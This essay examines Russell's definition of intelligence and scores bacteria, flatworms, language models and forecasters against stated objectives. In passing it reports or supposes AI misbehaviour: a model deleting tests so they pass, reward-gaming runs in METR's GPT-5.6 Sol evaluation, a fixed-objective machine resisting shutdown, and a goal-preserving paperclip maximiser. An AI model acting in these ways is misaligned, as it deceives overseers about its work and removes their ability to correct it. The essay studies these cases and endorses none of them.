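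A more serious problem is that the usefulness of attributing a goal to a system depends on what the observer knows. A technician who understands every part of the thermostat may gain nothing by attributing a goal to it, but it would be odd if that made the thermostat less intelligent. An evaluator can avoid this problem by stating an objective in advance and scoring every system against it. We can then say how well the thermostat keeps the house at 20 degrees without settling whether it really has that goal.

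We must specify the objective before judging an agent's behaviour, because afterwards we can always find an objective that makes the behaviour look perfect. For any agent function *f*, we can let *U* be 1 for every history that *f* would produce in the environments of **E** and 0 for every other history. Then V(*f*, **E**) = 1, however foolish *f* is. For example, if a traveller misses his flight to Rome, we could say that he wanted another afternoon in Paris. To rule this out, we need evidence about the objective that is independent of the result, such as what the traveller said beforehand, what a designer wrote down, or what the agent keeps trying to do when something gets in its way. We need the same kind of independent evidence to claim that a bacterium is looking for glucose.

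Stating the objective in advance still doesn't guarantee that the agent shares it. A child who finds a pattern-completion test boring may tick boxes at random so that she can go out and play. She does badly by the test's objective but quite well by her own. Her low score is an accurate record of her performance, but it is poor evidence of her ability to complete patterns.

### What is a language model trying to do?

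In 2022, Russell described language models such as GPT-3 as "trained to predict the next word in a sequence". Developers usually then train the model with rewards, such as for giving answers that human raters like. The model's objective could therefore be to predict text, to earn reward or to do what a user asks, and systems can rank differently depending on which objective is used to compare them.

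Suppose we ask three models 100 factual questions. The answer people usually give is correct for 60 of them and wrong for the other 40, and the raters make the same mistake on 20 of those 40. The first model always gives the usual answer, the second gives whichever answer the raters believe, and the third always gives the correct answer.

| Model | Matches the usual answer | Raters approve | Correct |
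|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual answer | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Gives the raters' answer | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Gives the correct answer | 60 | 80 | 100 |

Each model ranks first on one objective. In practice, training for prediction scores the probability a model gives to each next word, not whole answers, but the objectives still conflict because a perfect predictor of human writing has to predict the errors in it. Someone who wants answers should use the last column. A better predictor doesn't always give better answers, but a developer who wants to know whether the first stage of training has worked should still measure prediction.

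None of these columns shows what the model itself is pursuing, if anything. A reward signal changes a program during training, but the resulting program need not aim at that signal afterwards. Still, how useful it is to speak of a program's goals depends partly on how it was trained. A system that learns only to predict gets better at each output separately. Many reinforcement learning programs instead estimate the long-term return of an action. *Reflections on Richard Sutton's Interview* (2025) explains that this lets them learn from rewards that come much later. Such a program can give up something now to be in a better position later, which by Sutton's test is a good reason to describe it in terms of outcomes.

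Researchers disagree about whether reward captures everything we mean by a goal. In a conversation published by AIhub, an interviewer suggested that an agent trying to maximise reward in a general enough setting would become generally intelligent, and Sutton answered that this was "not unfair". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the assumption that all goals amount to maximising reward as one of the field's dogmas. The table shows a practical reason for caution, because the reward there is the raters' approval, while the user wanted the truth.

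The user's request can also be ambiguous. If a programmer tells a model to make all the tests pass, the model could fix the program or delete the tests. Deleting them satisfies the literal instruction, but hardly any programmer would call it success. An evaluator who checks only whether any test still fails will count both as successes.

### Can an intelligent machine have a stupid goal?

Russell's own examples are more drastic. In one, a superintelligent climate control system has the job of bringing carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels and concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell does not believe that a truly intelligent machine would do this. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, argues that human intelligence is an integrated system, in which one cannot easily separate reasoning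 from emotions, desires and a sense of self. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives together with its other abilities, as part of human society, and its common sense and values would restrain it. She admits she cannot prove this.

In the Munk Debates podcast episode *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* (2021), Mitchell and Russell disagreed about whether a machine's goals affect how intelligent it is. Mitchell said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue good or harmful goals, and that it is very difficult to put everything people care about into a single objective.

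Russell and Mitchell were partly arguing about a word. The AI system in the climate example succeeds completely if we score it by carbon dioxide, but does about as badly as possible if we score it by what its owners wanted. Russell's definition allows both scores, as long as we say which objective we are using. Mitchell would not call the system intelligent at all, though it is just as dangerous whatever we call it. Ordinary usage partly supports her, since we don't usually call people intelligent for solving a small problem in a way that causes a much larger one.

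They also disagree about the factual question of whether a machine that is competent at many things would come to care about what people want. Competence does not seem to guarantee that it would. The machine would probably have to understand what people want, since it could not get far in a world full of people without predicting them, but a confidence trickster also understands what his victims want. Machines that learn among people may pick up their values, as Mitchell expects, but the trickster also learned among people and did not come to care about what his victims want.

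Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI is a risk to humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon think that the claim about control requires *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater, and so includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis, in their view, is true only of *instrumental intelligence*, or skill in reaching given goals, and they cite Russell's definition as an example of this. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

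Müller and Cannon object to making the whole argument about instrumental intelligence. A chess program that knows nothing beyond the board is harmless, they say, however well it plays. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it needs electricity and that people might get in its way. In their view, a machine that can think about the world beyond the game should also be able to consider whether winning is so important. An adult playing against a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a machine should be able to think that killing all humans would help it win, but not that some things matter more than winning.

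Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can consider both thoughts, but will judge them by the goal it already has. Suppose a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is still the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal. Häggström describes one case in which it would change. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine takes up ecosystem protection, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. Even then the first machine is reasoning about how to maximise paperclips, so the argument requires only instrumental intelligence.

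This is a good answer to the claim that a machine able to reflect on its goals would be bound to improve them, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what the machine would do. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not see that ecosystems are more valuable. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would always have been to maximise paperclips only until it met a worthier goal. This reply comes close to choosing the utility function after seeing the behaviour, and it would be true whatever the machine did. Häggström also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that could change a machine's goal.

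Russell's definition measures how well an agent achieves an objective, not whether the objective is worth having. An adult who lets a child win a game gets 0 if the objective is to win, and perhaps a perfect score if it is to give the child a pleasant afternoon. Someone has to choose between these objectives before V can measure success. If the agent changes its objective halfway through, the evaluator also has to decide whether to score it by the old objective or the new one.

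### Why Russell doesn't want to build machines to his own definition

Russell agrees that nobody should build the climate system, but he thinks the usual way of doing AI leads towards it. In this approach, which he calls the *standard model*, people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. People can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too.

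In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls the field's guiding idea, "The more intelligent the better", a mistake, because if a machine has the wrong objective, being better at achieving it does more damage. His example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which typically aim to maximise clicks. Showing people what they like is one way to get clicks, but according to Russell the algorithms also learn to change the users. He doesn't consider these algorithms particularly intelligent, and he asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent one could do.

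Russell's alternative keeps most of the definition but changes whose objectives count. In a *New York Times* article quoted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), he wrote that machines are beneficial "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve ...". Since we cannot state these objectives fully, he wants machines to be uncertain about them. He expects such machines to be easier to control and more likely to defer to people.

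A small calculation, also with invented numbers, shows why uncertainty might have this effect. A traveller asks a machine for a cheap ticket to Rome, and the cheapest one involves a night on an airport bench. Booking it is worth 50 points if she cares only about the price and −100 if she would hate sleeping there. Asking her first loses 2 points, and booking nothing is worth 0.

| What the machine believes | Value of booking at once | Value of asking first |
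|---|---|---|
| Only the price matters | 50 | 48 |
| A 40% chance that she would hate it | −10 | 28 |

A machine that is certain of its objective books the ticket without asking. The uncertain machine asks first. With probability 0.6 she says yes and it gains 50, and otherwise it books nothing, so the expected value of asking is 0.6 × 50 − 2 = 28. It does this without a separate rule telling it to consult people. It also has a reason to let her stop it, because if she tries to, that is evidence that she doesn't want what it is about to do. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist because, as Russell says of a robot that has to fetch coffee, it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

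We can still score the uncertain machine with V, but the utility function is now the traveller's, and the machine has to learn it as part of the task. The machine's good behaviour depends on it being uncertain enough about what she wants. In this example, asking loses 2 points but avoids a loss of 100 if she would object, so it raises the expected score only if the chance that she would object is more than 2 percent. A machine that wrongly put this chance at 1 percent would book the night on the bench without asking, just like a machine built on the standard model.

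## Scoring a bacterium and other living things

The simplest organism Russell applies his definition to is *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human lower intestine. It has about half a dozen long, hairlike flagella that rotate at the base. When they turn counterclockwise, they twine together into a propeller and the cell swims in a straight line, called a *run*. When they turn clockwise, the cell *tumbles* on the spot and then sets off in a new direction. A run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*.

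A cell that ran and tumbled on a fixed pattern would wander at random. It would find more glucose than a cell that stayed put, but Russell would not call it particularly intelligent, because its movements would not depend on its surroundings. Real *E. coli* tumbles less when the glucose concentration is rising and more when it is falling. Its runs towards glucose therefore last longer than its runs away from it, and the cell gradually moves up the gradient even though each new direction is random. Its action (swimming towards glucose) is now likely to achieve what it wants (more glucose), given what it has perceived (a rising concentration). Russell adds "let's assume" to the part about wanting because an observer ascribes this objective to the cell.

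### The objection from evolution

Russell argues that the bacterium deserves credit for its behaviour even though evolution built that behaviour into its genes. He calls denying it credit for that reason "a dangerous line of reasoning", because evolution also built the basic design of the human brain into human genes, and his readers presumably don't want to deny their own intelligence on that basis. Genes could not specify in advance where the glucose would be, or where people would leave their keys, so evolution gave both organisms a way of finding things.

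This is a good reply to the view that an inherited ability can't count as intelligence. It is weaker against the view that evolution produced all of *E. coli*'s ability but only part of a person's. People also solve problems that evolution didn't prepare them for, and Russell agrees that *E. coli* does not. He imagines an environment in which every glucose gradient leads only to a spot of phenol, which poisons the cell. The bacterium would keep following the gradients, because "It never learns." A cell that ignored glucose and moved at random would probably do better there. If we give the randomly moving cell a score of 0, *E. coli* gets a negative score in this environment and a positive one in the intestine.

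### What the cell remembers

Russell also writes that *E. coli*, as far as anyone can tell, has no memory of its earlier positions. A cell that leaves one spot and finds no food at the next is therefore as likely to go back as to try somewhere new. He is right about positions, but the cell needs some memory to detect a rising concentration, because it is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably. *Twists and turns*, a review of forty years of research on swimming bacteria, explains that the cell compares its surroundings now with those of a few seconds ago.

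The mechanism is purely chemical. When molecules of an attractive substance bind to receptors on the cell's surface, they make an enzyme called CheA less active. CheA produces the signal that causes tumbling, so the cell runs for longer. Two other enzymes then slowly add or remove small chemical tags, called methyl groups, on the receptors until CheA is as active as usual. The tags therefore record the recent concentration, and the cell responds to the difference between that record and what it senses now. The record seems to outlast a tumble. *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember* (Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri, 2011) points out that many earlier models assumed that the memory is erased at every tumble, which experiments do not support.

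### How much the cell knows about the gradient

To measure how well *E. coli* does, we need a numerical objective. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) used the cell's average speed up a chemical gradient. They connected two reservoirs of methyl-aspartate, which attracts the cells, with a channel one millimetre long. The concentration in the second reservoir was 10 to 49 percent higher than in the first. The cells swam at 22.6 micrometres per second, but they moved up the gradient at an average of only about 0.4 micrometres per second when it was shallowest and 1.7 when it was steepest.

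Mattingly and colleagues also measured how much information the cells got about the gradient. They stuck other cells to glass, changed the concentration around them by 10 percent at a time, and used fluorescent proteins to follow the activity of CheA. They also recorded how much this activity fluctuated when the concentration stayed the same. From the response and the fluctuations, they calculated that a cell in a shallow gradient gets about 0.01 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A cell would need about one bit per second to know before every tumble whether it was going up or down the gradient. With 0.01 bits per run, it has about as much information as someone who guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly 56 percent of the time.

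This is enough to make progress, because small advantages add up over many runs. Mattingly and colleagues derived the highest speed that any cell swimming in this way can reach with a given amount of information:

*v* / *v*₀ ≤ *F* × √(ln 2 × *I* / 12*D*)

Here *v* is the average speed up the gradient, *v*₀ is the swimming speed and *I* is the information in bits per second. *D* measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course, and *F* depends on how often the cell runs and tumbles. For a typical *E. coli* cell, *F* is 0.53. At 0.01 bits per second, the limit is about 6 percent of the swimming speed. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times as much information to climb the gradient twice as fast. The real cells climbed at 66 percent of the limit, give or take 5 percentage points, so they use their limited information efficiently.

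### A score between no sensing and perfect sensing

Molecules reach a cell by diffusion, at random moments, so even a perfect counter would get a noisy reading. This noise might be why the cells get so little information. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria sense almost as accurately as the noise allows, and most researchers accepted this for nearly fifty years. They assumed that a cell has to work out the direction of the gradient within a single run. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2025) showed that this assumption is too strict, since a cell can be wrong in many runs and still climb the gradient on average.

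They then compared real cells with an ideal cell that registers every molecule arriving at its receptors. In a fairly dilute solution of aspartate, about 120,000 molecules arrive each second. In very shallow gradients, *E. coli* gets at most about 1.4 percent of the information available to the ideal cell. In the steepest gradient they considered, it gets about 10 percent, partly because even a poor sensor can detect a strong signal.

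We can turn this into a normalised score. The baseline is a cell that runs and tumbles without sensing anything, whose average speed up the gradient is zero. The reference is the ideal cell. Speed depends on the square root of information, so *E. coli* scores about √0.014 ≈ 0.12 in very shallow gradients and √0.10 ≈ 0.32 in the steepest. Simulations by Mattingly and colleagues agreed well with the square-root rule. Other references give very different scores:

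| Reference performance (score 1) | Shallow gradient | Steep gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming straight up the gradient | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| An ideal cell that registers every molecule | about 0.1 | about 0.3 |
| The best use of the information that *E. coli* actually gets | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The first row is unfair to the bacterium, because no cell that picks its directions blindly can swim straight up a gradient. The last row is generous, because it treats the cell's poor sensing as part of the environment. The middle row comes closest to Russell's definition, but it depends on the assumptions that the ideal cell has the same swimming speed and run length as *E. coli* and that the gradient is shallow and does not change. The figures describe a typical cell; Mattingly and colleagues estimate that the best 5 percent of cells get at least about five times as much of the available information,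 which would roughly double their score.

The score also measures only how well the cell climbs a gradient. The cell may need to save energy, stay at the top once it gets there, and detect many other substances. It has different receptors for these, and having several kinds side by side weakens its response to any one substance. The ideal cell has none of these problems, and nobody knows whether a real cell could be built to match it. A bounded-optimal bacterium, one that runs the best program its tiny body allows, might therefore score well below 1. The best habits may also differ from place to place. In liquid, *E. coli* tumbles more often than is best for climbing, but in a soft gel frequent tumbling may help it escape dead ends.

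The physical limit is also hard to calculate. An earlier study of the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* put its accuracy within a factor of about six of the limit. Mattingly and colleagues object that this calculation allowed the ideal cell to average over only 0.1 seconds at a time. They think it should be allowed 0.45 seconds, which would put the limit about ninety times further away.

Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, doubts that low information means poor performance. In his model, noise makes some of a bacterium's runs too long and others too short, but equally in all directions, so the errors cancel and the bacterium still climbs a shallow gradient at the same average speed. The amoeba *Dictyostelium* is more vulnerable to noise because it chooses its direction by comparing concentrations across its body, so a wrong reading can send it the wrong way.

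This explains how *E. coli* can manage with so little information, but it doesn't show that more would be useless. In Endres's model, the strength of the cell's response to a change in concentration is fixed. A noisy cell that responded more strongly would mostly react to its own noise, but a cell with clearer readings could probably respond more strongly without this problem. An earlier commentary, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026), reports that the ideal cell climbed a few times faster in the simulations. Endres also wants more detailed simulations that do not rely on the same information theory. Until someone runs them, the middle row of the table is less certain than the first, which needs only measured speeds.

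### From nerve nets to brains

Russell's next step up from *E. coli* is electrical signalling, which first evolved in single-celled organisms around a billion years ago. Multicellular animals later developed neurons, which carry signals at up to 120 metres per second. The first neurons formed *nerve nets*, which spread through the whole body and have no centre. A jellyfish has no brain, but its nerve net lets it swim by making muscle cells across a wide area contract at the right moment. Speed and coordination raise an animal's expected success at tasks that must be done quickly, such as escaping a predator.

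Brains came later, along with complex sense organs such as eyes and ears. An animal that can see food across a field can act on a much better percept than a cell that has to bump into molecules. The human brain has about a hundred billion neurons and a quadrillion connections between them. Animals learn by changing the strength of connections between neurons, which helps them in environments their ancestors never encountered. An animal that could link the taste of glucose with the phenol that follows might escape Russell's trap.

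An animal needs some sign of how well it is doing for learning to help. Russell compares the brain's dopamine-based reward system to the glucose-seeking mechanism of *E. coli*, though the reward system is much more complex and allows for delayed rewards. People learn to want money, for example, even though they can't eat it. But reward is an imperfect sign. The pygmy three-toed sloth, which lives on a small island off Panama, appears to be addicted to a Valium-like substance in the mangrove leaves it eats, and may be going extinct. Eating the leaves scores well if the sloth's objective is reward, but badly if its objective is to have descendants.

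Learning can also speed up evolution. The psychologist James Baldwin and the British ethologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan independently proposed this in 1896, and it is now called the *Baldwin effect*. Russell explains it by representing an animal's instincts as a six-digit code. Suppose the best code is 472116. If every response is fixed at birth, evolution has to find all six digits, out of a million possibilities. If the animal can learn the last three digits during its lifetime, evolution has to find only 472\*\*\*, out of a thousand possibilities.

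Learning does not necessarily reduce the total number of trials. A thousand inherited codes, each with a thousand endings to test, still make a million combinations. But an animal can test many endings in one lifetime, while testing another code takes a new animal. The advantage depends on the animal surviving its mistakes and on its rewards favouring the same behaviour as evolution, which the sloth's rewards do not. Russell notes that computer simulations support the effect, and that a civilisation strengthens it by protecting the young while they learn and passing on what others have found out.

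### Comparing organisms with blind search

Speed up a gradient is no use for scoring an animal that is doing something else. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure that they think works for any organism and any problem. They compare the cost of solving the problem by blind search with the cost to the organism, and count the difference in powers of ten:

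*K* = log₁₀ (cost of blind search / cost to the organism)

An organism with a *K* of 0 does no better than chance, one with a *K* of 1 is ten times as efficient as chance, and one with a *K* of 2 is a hundred times as efficient.

Their first example is *Dictyostelium* crawling 100 micrometres to a food source. They estimate that a blind search would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, based on measurements of how the amoeba wanders when it has nothing to follow. They take the real time to be about 100 seconds, so *K* is between 2.18 and 2.30. Covering 100 micrometres in that time implies a speed of 60 micrometres per minute, which is high for this amoeba. At 10 micrometres per minute, *K* would be about 1.5.

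The second example is a flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*. When researchers put these worms in a solution of barium chloride, about 83 percent of them lost their heads within three days. By day 37, the worms had grown new heads that tolerated barium. About 2,700 of the worm's gene transcripts had changed in activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needed to find the right combination of ten of these, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possibilities. If each of the worm's 100,000 or so stem cells tested one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so *K* is about 21.

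Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a conservative estimate, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the worm needed the right combination of ten transcripts. If it needed only five, *K* would be about 8.6. If it needed ten but a billion different combinations worked, *K* would be about 12. There is also no evidence that the worm tests combinations. It may have a general response to disturbed salt levels that happens to work against barium. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that *K* is "only as good as the null model", meaning the description of the blind search, but they consider it an advantage that researchers must state one to use their formula.

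Another problem is that *K* grows with the size of the task. The swimming data that Mattingly and colleagues published in 2021 allow a rough calculation for *E. coli*. Without a gradient, a cell would take about 5,500 seconds to wander one millimetre. In the steepest gradient in the study, it takes about 580 seconds, so *K* is about 1. Over a centimetre, climbing takes ten times as long but wandering takes a hundred times as long, so *K* is about 2, although the cell is doing the same thing. A person who reads a 21-digit code off a slip of paper and opens a lock with it gets a *K* of about 21, the same as the flatworm. *K* measures how much better than chance an organism does at a particular task, so the flatworm's higher score doesn't show that it is more intelligent than an amoeba that was doing a different task.

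### Is any of this intelligence?

The idea that single cells have something like a mind is old. *The cognitive cell* quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that "from the amoeba to Einstein is just one step". According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, the philosopher Fred Adams objects that biologists who say cells "learn" or "decide" are using metaphors. In his view, real cognition requires representations, which are inner states that are about something, present it in a certain way and can be false. For example, a person can believe that there is milk in the fridge when there is none.

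Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that flatworms have a simple form of this. After a certain drug treatment, a worm still looks normal, with one head, but if it is cut, the middle piece grows two heads. The treatment changes a pattern of electrical voltages in the worm's body, and they interpret this pattern as a stored plan for a body that the worm does not yet have. This is an interesting answer for flatworms, but it doesn't apply to *E. coli*, because the methyl groups on its receptors record the last few seconds and nothing suggests that they describe anything in the future.

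Russell can answer more simply, because his definition judges the cell by what it does, without requiring it to have representations. Adams could accept every number in the table above and still refuse to call the cell a thinker, so the two disagree mainly about what the word should cover. Facchin argues in *Why can't we say what cognition is* that cognitive science cannot currently supply an agreed definition of cognition, so appealing to one won't settle the disagreement. An older criterion counts an organism as cognitive only if feedback from its actions adjusts its senses. According to *Decision-making without a brain*, a study of how a slime mould chooses between two options with uncertain rewards, some researchers think the signalling system of *E. coli* does the same job in this feedback as a nervous system.

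The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to comparisons across species for a different reason. In her view, an ability such as memory belongs to the particular body parts that evolved to produce it, so using the same word for a bacterium and a mammal ignores their separate histories. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that two kinds of memory work alike, but it matters less for a score, because we can time how long a bacterium and a mammal take to reach food without assuming that they find it the same way.

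A 2021 review by Loy and colleagues found limited evidence for associative learning in single-celled organisms, including *E. coli*, and noted that other researchers had failed to reproduce some of the results. This supports Russell's claim that the bacterium never learns. If a careful experiment showed *E. coli* learning to avoid the phenol, Russell would have to score it higher, but Adams would still ask what the cell was representing.

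## Scoring language models and people on the same task

An evaluator can give a programmer and a language model the same instructions, tools and test of success, whereas it is hard to find a task that suits both a bacterium and a flatworm. The evaluator still has to choose which people to compare the model with, and how much time and money each side may spend. These choices can affect a score more than the choice of model.

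### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person, so the horizon is not how long the model takes.

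METR published its Time Horizon 1.1 suite in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each comes with a program that checks the answer. The agent is a language model with software that gives it tools. *U* is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The people are paid professionals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that they have about five years of experience on average and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

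*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. METR could not get valid times this way for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

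ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the human time. α is higher for more capable models, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when *p* is 50 percent, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. Suppose that a model has a horizon of two hours and that β is 0.6. The curve then gives these chances:

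| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

This model would complete nearly a quarter of the eight-hour tasks but fail one in seven of the fifteen-minute ones. It would succeed at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes.

Horizons have grown quickly. The blog emptysqua.re lists a horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). The metavert.io page *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, which has few tasks that the newest models fail.

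In June 2026 METR got three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs by changing how it counted those in which the model had exploited bugs or broken the rules of the task. METR's standard practice is to count them as failures, which gave 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

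In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results. The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In one of these tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, but they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. No program can check such work, so a model's score depends on who judges the work as well as on which people the model is compared with.

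### What moves a time horizon

Apart from the treatment of rule-breaking, the human times affect the result most. If people had taken twice as long on every task, log₂ *t* would be higher by 1 for every task, and every model's horizon would double with no change in the model's performance. The doubling time of horizons across model generations would stay the same, because every horizon would be multiplied by the same factor.

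ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, fits this reasoning. It found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test the effect of METR giving harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and horizons would have been growing faster than METR's chart shows.

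METR's estimates of how long tasks take people have two known biases, which work in opposite directions. Its average leaves out failed attempts, so a task that one person finishes in two hours and three others give up on can still count as a two-hour task. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert, because its testers don't know the projects they work on. An employee who knows the code might need twenty minutes to fix a fault that takes a newcomer two hours. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could complete in two hours.

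Estimated horizons also depend on which tasks are chosen and how the curve is fitted. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

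Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal multiples of time are equal steps in difficulty. They reanalysed the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, human time is almost unrelated to how hard a task is for a model. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that a model with a horizon of 15 minutes may be only slightly better than one with a horizon of 4 minutes.

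### Rediscovering a human method

The research group Epoch AI compared models with a human discovery instead of with human working time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. The baseline was a strong existing method, and the reference was SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the chips used to train AI). A model's normalised score was the share of SDPO's improvement over the baseline that the model's own method achieved.

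On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared results after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's method achieved 2 percent according to Epoch's full report, and Owen and Bye describe it as failing to improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs. Epoch excluded the resulting gains because, even with a useless method, the best of several runs will usually beat the baseline by luck.

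SDPO is a demanding reference because it is an idea that worked well enough to publish. Many researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably also fall short of it, so the result does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol has 15 percent of a typical researcher's ability. To place researchers on the scale, Epoch would have to give several of them the same starting code and budget. It would also have to repeat the comparison with other discoveries, since a model that fails to find something like SDPO might do better on a different problem.

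*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks of AI research cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Epoch's test has an advantage over them because a model had to come up with the idea, build it and decide when to stop, and anyone can still check the score.

### Forecasting a hurricane's path

Weather forecasts can be scored against an outcome that no forecaster can influence. For hurricanes, the task is to predict where the storm's centre will be at set times over the next five days, and the error is the distance between the predicted position and the one that observers later record. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compares Google DeepMind's forecasting model, which is not a language model, with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center for the 2026 season up to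 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts did, by up to 30 percent at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. A 30 percent improvement means, for example, missing by 210 kilometres on average instead of 300.

Neither side could have memorised the answers, since the storms had not yet happened. But some storms are much easier to predict than others, so a fair comparison has to use the same storms and starting times for both.

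The choice that matters most is to use the official forecast as the human reference, because the forecasters use AI models. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that the center has used such models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. So Lowry compared the model with experts who could consult it. If they had copied its forecasts exactly, they would have tied with it. For the period Lowry covered, the experts would on average have predicted the paths better by giving the model more weight.

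A forecaster may prefer to change the official forecast gradually, because people would find it hard to decide whether to leave if the expected landfall moved by 200 kilometres every few hours. An average distance doesn't measure this benefit. The uncertainty is also larger than the number of forecasts suggests. Successive forecasts of one storm tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a hundred forecasts of five storms are much weaker evidence than one forecast of each of a hundred storms.

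### A language model in a robot's body

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. If the body is part of the environment, as Legg and Hutter propose, this score measures how well the model copes with a body that its developers did not design it to control.

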